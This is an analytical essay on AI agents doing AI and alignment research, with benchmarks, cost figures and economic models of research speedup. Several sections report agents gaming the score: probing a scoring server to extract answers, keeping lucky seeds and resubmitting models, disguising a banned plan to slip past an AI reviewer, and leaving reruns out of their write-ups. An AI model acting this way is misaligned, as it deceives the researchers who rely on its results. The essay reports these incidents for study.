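Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

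In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and scored 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time in total, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model calls, or $22 per hour of agent time.

Better thinking alone doesn't explain that difference. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The authors were also tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and started with working code for the old ones.

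Speed explains little of it either. Five days is not much shorter than seven, and a training run could take nearly two hours however quickly an agent wrote the code. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. But the agents raised their scores by building on earlier results, and extra copies can't speed up a series of experiments that each depend on the one before.

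The way the agents worked is the best evidence of how good a single instance is. Each agent proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the training and analysed the results by itself. In development runs, agents did worse when the researchers gave them a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, they tested doubtful assumptions with experiments that took little compute before starting a full training run, as an experienced researcher would. They succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and the researchers described a few of their ideas as alien. One of these ideas, which scored 0.75, keeps only the training examples whose labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples internally.

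The agents could also send their predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and get an exact score each time. Making many low-effort attempts works best under those conditions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring let the agents tune against the test data, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method works on fresh data.

The researchers then put two of the agents' methods through a harder test on maths and coding tasks, where the models judged whether a solution was correct. The researchers could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic says is still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths and made the strong model worse on code.

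### Nine copies with the same idea

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment with two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the strong model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents in the other team got no such hints, and they soon settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human baseline.

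To track the variety of ideas, the researchers sorted them into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents on nine different approaches give 3.2 bits. With six agents on self-training and three on one other approach, the figure is 0.9, and with all nine on the same approach it is zero. Wen and colleagues call the fall in variety "entropy collapse".

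The experimenters also asked Claude for a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but that list leaned heavily towards self-training too. Further rounds of sampling and debate helped but didn't solve the problem. Giving each agent a vague hint prevented the collapse in variety. This took little effort, but the hints came from the people who set up the experiment, and a team with a thousand copies would need many more of them or some other source of variety. Each condition had only one team, so luck may also explain some of the gap between conditions.

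### Gaming the score

Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. These shortcuts would be sensible in ordinary work, but they don't help researchers learn how to train a strong model from weak labels.

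Agents used another trick to get correct answers from the scoring server. Each test question had two possible answers. An agent could submit its predictions, change its answer to a single question, and submit again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. In another case, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation.

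None of the human researchers had predicted the tricks the agents used to cheat. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very tight, at around 10 in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the offending entries. Whether an agent can think of such a trick depends on its own ability, but nine agents with 800 hours and unlimited scoring also had many chances to stumble on one.

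### A test on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, using clues such as the weak model's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction matches the label. It then corrects the labels, trains the strong model on them, and uses the trained model to correct them again.

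This method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, although at least one other had scored above 0.9 on the small models.

The researchers suspect that their trial was at fault. They tested a single idea, and they asked the model for its opinion in the simplest possible way, as a forced choice between A and B, which gave signals too weak to correct the labels. But they also say that the agents tend to come up with ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. If so, the remedy is to let agents search on something closer to the real target, where the same budget buys fewer attempts.

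### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 used a newer model and a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five instances of Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten alignment failures. Each team worked for up to 48 hours, in cycles built around a half-hour training run, and its members posted their code and results to a shared forum.

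Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third gets 43%, while an ordinary average would be 63%. A method that doesn't improve on any one benchmark gets zero overall, so an agent can't win by specialising in a single test.

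| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
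| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
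| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

The agents did best on reward hacking, where they tried the fewest methods, and worst on sycophancy, where they tried the most. This is partly because a run ended early if its scores levelled off. Still, some of these failures were clearly much easier to fix than others, and extra attempts did not compensate for that.

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

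The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them, while the agents got a score after every attempt and could change course. The agents' reported result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the humans had between one and seven ideas for each failure. The best of 150 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1.0, so the agents could have won with ideas no better than the humans' on average.

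Chen and colleagues accept most of this. They say that taking the maximum of noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and they don't treat the study as a direct comparison between AI and human researchers. They also doubt that their 28 participants represent the strongest people in the field, since researchers at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop a good idea. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods at a scale people can't match, and people refine what the agents find.

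The agents' gains are at least partly real, because their methods passed tests that the agents had not optimised for. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For almost every failure, the method chosen for further testing also beat the untrained model in Petri, an automated audit that, like the test Leike cited, uses tempting scenarios. Neither test compared the agents' methods with the human ideas.

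The study also gives a rough idea of how good a single instance's ideas are. An AI judge scored the novelty of the agents' winning method at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, against 36 and 41 for the human ideas. These scores are about human-level, though novelty is only one part of a good idea. Most of the agents' methods followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a well-known 2023 paper.

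Unlike Wen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that teams with more varied ideas did not score better. Giving five agents different human-written directions did not help. Neither did starting from a researcher's idea, when they compared 30 runs that did so with 30 that did not. The agents may not have needed the help, because they had a survey of earlier work to read before they began, and many people had already written about the failures they were fixing.

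Sharing results may have mattered more. When the researchers removed the forum from the sycophancy experiment, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey lowered the best score from 29.4% to 20.7%. But each condition was run only once, and the two starting scores differ by about 6 points, roughly the same as the drop from removing the forum.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, less than the company paid one researcher for an hour. The April figure of $22 is higher partly because it includes the computing power for training.

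Speed played a small part here too. The agents took almost as long to overtake the people as the people were given to think. A team of five agents that ran for the full 48 hours and tried 150 methods completed one about every 19 minutes, but each agent needed about 96 minutes per method, including 30 minutes for the training run. The team's advantage came from having five agents work around the clock on tests that were quick, automatic and fairly hard to game.

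That advantage would shrink if the tests took longer. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. If each method took two days to test, five agents would test 5 methods in 48 hours rather than 150 methods.

Two details weaken the claim that the fixes left the models' general ability intact. The check rejected a method only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge, maths or following instructions fell clearly outside the margin of error, which takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with tests of this size. The score for following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

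They also found cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a banned plan to get it past an AI reviewer. Only the lucky resubmissions ever worked, and none became a reported result. The researchers caution that these agents made little effort to avoid detection.

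The paper's last experiment resembles the third step of the bootstrapping plan, in which an AI aligns a somewhat more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

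This is the most encouraging result for the plan so far, but the successor was barely more capable than its teacher and had already had some alignment training. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 tries, measured on the same audit used to pick the winner. Humans chose both the Petri audit and the ten failures, so Sonnet 5 did not have to find out what was wrong with the model.

### Research without a reliable score

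The same Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no benchmark to measure its progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

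For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credit for running experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors graded its papers as if they were reviewing for a leading AI conference. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own initial ones. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours.

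More speed or computing power would have done little for these agents, because both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. They could also start helper agents at any time, so they were not short of labour.

The agents did send their drafts to AI reviewers, whose comments included many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the reviews listed the fatal flaws beside many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think the AI reviewers might help train better agents. However, they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything, because there were only two papers to judge and both were bad. If the reviewers reject everything, a company could not use them to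 pick the best of a thousand attempts.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same question using their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the weakness was not unique to Claude.

Epoch AI's test in October 2026 fits less well with the idea that agents only need a good score to aim at, because this task had one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a new way to train a model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it, and the models had no internet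 access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI adjusted for that and excluded gains from reruns. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then hid the shortfall by rerunning almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew what this would do. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is the lucky-winner problem again, except that here the repeated attempts produced nothing besides the lucky result. With more computing power, the agents would have had more chances to mislead themselves or their readers.

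Knowing about the SDPO technique was not enough to reproduce it fully either. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when it had the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

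Much of the difference from Anthropic's studies comes from the starting point. Anthropic's agents competed with methods that scored around 0.2 or with models that nobody had trained to avoid the failure, so they had a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's agents started from a strong existing method and had to find something new that beat it.

Epoch AI's comparison is also biased, but in favor of people. It compared one submission from each model with a technique that had already succeeded, out of everything that human researchers were trying at the time. The August study favored the agents, because it compared the best of their roughly 150 methods with a handful of first drafts by people. A typical human researcher given Epoch AI's task might well have fallen short too. The result therefore shows that the instances of 2026 could not reliably do what the best teams of people do, but not that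 an instance is worse than a good researcher.

Other tests of agents on AI research have had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several leading models compete to improve a measurable training result without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the winning results all resembled published ones. The models differed greatly at every stage, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results, which suggests that the quality of each instance matters a great deal even when there is a clear score to improve. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) likewise finds that agents are very good at optimising engineering, but that over long projects they are unstable and produce little that is new.

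### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% of them led to a published result.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they owe little to teamwork or to picking the best of many attempts at the same problem. In each of these cases, one instance did something no mathematician had managed, though some of the problems may have stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them. Still, "as good as a good human researcher" seems to underrate this model in mathematics.

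The number of copies explains the breadth of the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI put the typical effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. If a copy spent three hours on every problem, including the ones it failed to solve, a single copy would need 12,000 hours, or about 16 months, to get through the list. A thousand copies could do it in 12 hours. The problems are separate, so no copy has to wait for another, and extra copies speed up the work almost in proportion to their number.

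In mathematics, programs can also strictly check formal proofs, but some of these results have no formal proof. OpenAI warned that those might contain errors (Alex Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*), so readers have to find any mistakes themselves.

A company that is happy with any 372 results can ignore the failures, but one that needs the answer to a particular problem would, at this rate, fail to get it about ten times out of eleven. The 9% is an average over problems of very different difficulty, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of the remaining 3,600 or so the model could solve with more attempts and which it couldn't solve no matter how many copies ran.

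## Does research speed up as much as the AI workforce grows?

Mathematics suits a large AI workforce because a proof takes little besides thinking. Most AI research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. When a company adds a thousand agents, they waste some of their hours, some of their finished work matters little, and the rest has to share the same chips. As a result, AI research speeds up less than the workforce grows.

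Two quantities describe the later steps. Researcher uplift is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities advance, in calendar time, than they would without AI help. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from their own research teams in 2026, and outsiders dispute what some of those figures mean.

### From running time to code

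OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. At eight hours per workday, 3.1 workdays is 24.8 agent-hours (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*), or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

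The 3.1 figure measures running time, not useful output. An agent that spends an hour on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a few partners in April, gives an example of wasted hours. After the model had finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. The figure also doesn't account for how fast an agent works, so an agent-hour may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's time.

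Thomas Kwa's July 2026 METR note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The multiple had been 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In a 2025 METR trial with open-source developers, finished pieces of work had 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when the developers could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the middle of that wide range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. Some of the code is also for things that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. Kwa mentions a colleague's tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project.

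### From code to researcher uplift

Researchers also think, plan experiments, read results and talk to one another. Kwa assumes that they spent half their time coding before AI and that AI has not sped up anything else. He then uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

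The eightfold gain in code thus becomes a less than threefold gain in research. The estimate depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. If that share had been only 30%, the same formula would give a gain of about 1.9 times.

The estimated uplift depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code couldn't replace other work at all, each hour's worth of code would need an hour of thinking to go with it. Researchers with infinitely fast coding tools would then spend all their time thinking and could produce only twice as much code as before. Kwa rules this case out because they produced eight times as much. In the milder cases he considers plausible, the uplift stays within about 3% of 2.8. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and to about 2 after also correcting for padded code.

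Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, thinks the real increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, which by Kwa's formula would mean an uplift of only about 1.6.

In April, Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (the usual average for multiples) of about four. But people are poor judges of this. Kwa recalls a METR study in which developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that an earlier survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

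In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety organisation, objects that "productivity uplift" could mean several things. Three of them matter most here:

- Serial labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
- Parallel labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with the same skills.
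- Current work acceleration: this week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last of these can be high while the others are low. Suppose a researcher spends an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. That week's work would have taken about two weeks without AI, so the uplift on this measure is twofold, even though the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI and might barely miss it. For the same reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey, where value meant what the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

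Greenblatt guessed that serial acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55×, and he thought well-informed staff would put it closer to 1.5× than to 4×. If it were 4×, he would cut his median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away. He asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and say how long people spent answering it.

Kwa also uses "uplift" in the serial sense, but his estimate of 2.5 covers a period that ended about three months after Anthropic's survey, by which time agents had improved. The two guesses may therefore be closer than they look.

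### Experiments need chips

Researchers test a new training idea on a small model first, then on larger ones, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. Each test uses chips. If a company doubles its researchers but keeps the same chips, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. The company can still gain, because its researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, but it won't get twice the results.

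Economists describe this with the same kind of formula that Kwa used for code:

progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a).

Here labour and compute are measured as multiples of what the company had before, and the exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts. Greenblatt guesses that a is 0.55 for AI research. If so, doubling labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46, doubling compute multiplies it by about 1.37, and doubling both doubles it.

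His worked example starts from the fourfold uplift:

1. Four times the labour with the same compute speeds up AI research by 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15.
2. He credits research with about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from using more computing power to train the models, which better researchers don't speed up.
3. The progress multiplier is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75.

Greenblatt is unsure about the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows his steps applied to three estimates of uplift.

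| Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier, a = 0.3 | a = 0.55 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

*My picture of the present in AI* follows the same reasoning and gets similar numbers. It says that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to research, and research is only one source of progress.

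Anthropic also concluded that a fourfold uplift gives a progress multiplier below two. But it added that reaching two would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt thinks about 5.3 would be enough, and understands that the threshold is about 8 in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At an uplift of 40, his formula gives a multiplier of 5.4. For Anthropic's claim to be right, *a* in his formula would have to be about 0.25, which is below the range he finds plausible. The claim could also be right if the survey's "fourfold" overstates the real gain in labour, because an uplift of 40 on the same scale would then be a smaller real gain too. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

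Compute is also growing, independently of the agents. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's exponent multiplies the speed of research by about 1.6 a year even with no added labour. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, and AI labour would account for less than half of that gain, measured in doublings.

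Last August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. The number of chips allocated to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and the allocation to other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, which gives some idea of how scarce chips are. The shift also suggests that researchers can often replace one experiment with another, although a test on a weaker model may teach them less.

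### The penalty for duplicated work

The formula so far treats quadrupling the number of researchers as equivalent to making the same researchers work four times as fast. In practice, some of the added researchers repeat what others are doing, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) accounts for this by counting N researchers as only N^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.75, a value chosen only for illustration, 1,000 researchers do as much useful work as about 178 would if nobody overlapped.

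Extra speed escapes the penalty, because one researcher who works 20 times as fast knows what he or she has already tried. The labour in the formula then becomes

speed × (number of researchers)^λ.

Greenblatt likewise says that multiplying the number of AI workers is much less useful than speeding up each worker by the same factor. Anthropic agrees that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than twice the staff.

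Copies of one model should duplicate each other's work more than different people do, and Wen and colleagues' agents converged on a few approaches when they had no hints. But copies can read each other's results immediately, which may prevent some of the duplication. Nobody has measured λ for a large team of copies.

### When labour cannot replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas formula has no ceiling. With enough labour, a company could make any amount of progress on a fixed set of chips, because its researchers would always find a cleverer way to use them. In the strictest alternative, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and

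progress = the smaller of labour and compute.

A company whose researchers and chips are in balance today would then gain nothing from a larger AI workforce until it bought more chips.

There is a middle case in which labour can replace compute, but poorly:

progress = 1 ÷ (a ÷ labour + (1 − a) ÷ compute).

With compute fixed at 1, this has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the share of progress that depends on compute replacing the share of work that can't be split. If a is 0.55, the compute share is 0.45, so even unlimited labour makes research at most 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast.

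Take a company with 100 human researchers that puts the 1,000 instances to work on the same projects with the same chips. The instances supply 20,000 researcher-weeks of labour a week against the humans' 100, so raw labour rises 200-fold. With λ at 0.75, effective labour rises by

20 × (1,000 ÷ 100)^0.75 ≈ 112.

The speedup in research then depends on the role of compute.

| Assumption about compute | Speedup in research |
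|---|---|
| Compute doesn't matter | 112 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.7 | 27 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.55 | 13 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.3 | 4 |
| Labour replaces compute poorly, a = 0.55 | 2.2 |
| Labour can't replace compute | 1 |

The example is reliable only as evidence that research speeds up by much less than 200-fold. Greenblatt offers his formula for increases of less than about 30-fold and warns that it may be inaccurate beyond that. The calculation also assumes that an instance's research is as good as a person's, which the 2026 tests don't support for open-ended work.

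The speedup also depends on the kind of research. In the August experiment on ten alignment failures, each test was a half-hour training run on one graphics processor. A thousand instances could run such tests at once on 1,000 processors, fewer than the 1,400 or so chips it takes to run the instances themselves. Compute would hardly limit that work, so the speedup should be near the top of the table. If each instance needed 1,000 chips for its experiment, the thousand instances would need a million chips, about twice what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had for running all its models in 2025.

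This is a point in favour of the bootstrapping plans. If alignment experiments need less compute than capabilities experiments, the same AI labour speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. But many of the failures that worry alignment researchers may appear only in the largest models, and experiments on those need a lot of compute.

There is little evidence on which formula is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) fitted a more general version to data from four leading AI developers. Labour and compute looked like good substitutes when they counted all the compute available for research. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models, labour could hardly replace compute. So the estimate depends mostly on whether researchers can learn what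 they need from small experiments.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland explore this question in *Slow Corporations as an Intuition Pump for AI R&D Automation* (2025) by comparing three imaginary companies that use the same total compute but have very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
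| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| Chips (H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp has the labour that such a company would get in one calendar year from 200,000 AI researchers running 50 times as fast as people. Both have the same total compute, but AutomatedCorp's is spread over its longer working time.

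SlowCorp has a vast number of chips but only one week and 800 ordinary researchers, so most people would expect it to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. If cutting labour slows research that much, adding labour on a similar scale should speed it up by a similar amount. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

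The formulas give similar answers. With a = 0.55 and λ = 0.75, and ignoring differences in quality, NormalCorp should achieve about 17 times as much as SlowCorp. The same formula has AutomatedCorp achieving about 43 times as much as NormalCorp, so the authors' guess of 20 allows for steeper diminishing returns.

The thought experiment's weak point is that it infers the effect of gaining labour from the effect of losing it. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, and NormalCorp has just enough researchers for its chips, SlowCorp does much worse than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp does no better. It would be a coincidence if companies were now exactly at that point, but they are probably not far from it, because a company that spends sensibly hires until another researcher is worth no more than the chips the same money would buy. The thought experiment makes fixed proportions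 hard to believe, but it fits well with a formula in which the gains from adding labour beyond today's level shrink quickly.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic has tried to measure the progress multiplier, which could be used to check the formulas. It combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares how fast the score has risen recently with how fast it rose before. In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, the recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on when the recent period was taken to begin.

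Anthropic did not credit AI with the increase, because it interviewed the people behind the improvements it could identify and concluded that AI had given them little help. It also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found the contributions real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

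The company also argued that even if AI had caused the increase, models before Mythos Preview would be responsible. Greenblatt says this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had sped up progress that much, a stronger model should speed it up more.

By August, Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it might plausibly have passed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

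METR staff then spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

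METR's tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the multiplier due to AI would be about 1.7. Greenblatt's formula gives that multiplier only if researcher uplift is nearly four, which is the figure from Anthropic's survey half a year earlier and well above his own guess at that time. Newer models may have raised uplift a lot since then. Labour may also matter more than he assumed, or AI may account for less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

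The evidence has large gaps. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than its index showed, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers go faster.

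Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence against the strictest formula, under which a company at the limit of its chips gains nothing from more AI labour. It is weaker evidence against the milder formula, which caps the multiplier at 1.8 if a is 0.55 and research is responsible for two-thirds of progress. A multiplier of 1.7 is below that cap, but one above 1.8 would count against the formula.

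### Where companies and forecasters draw the line

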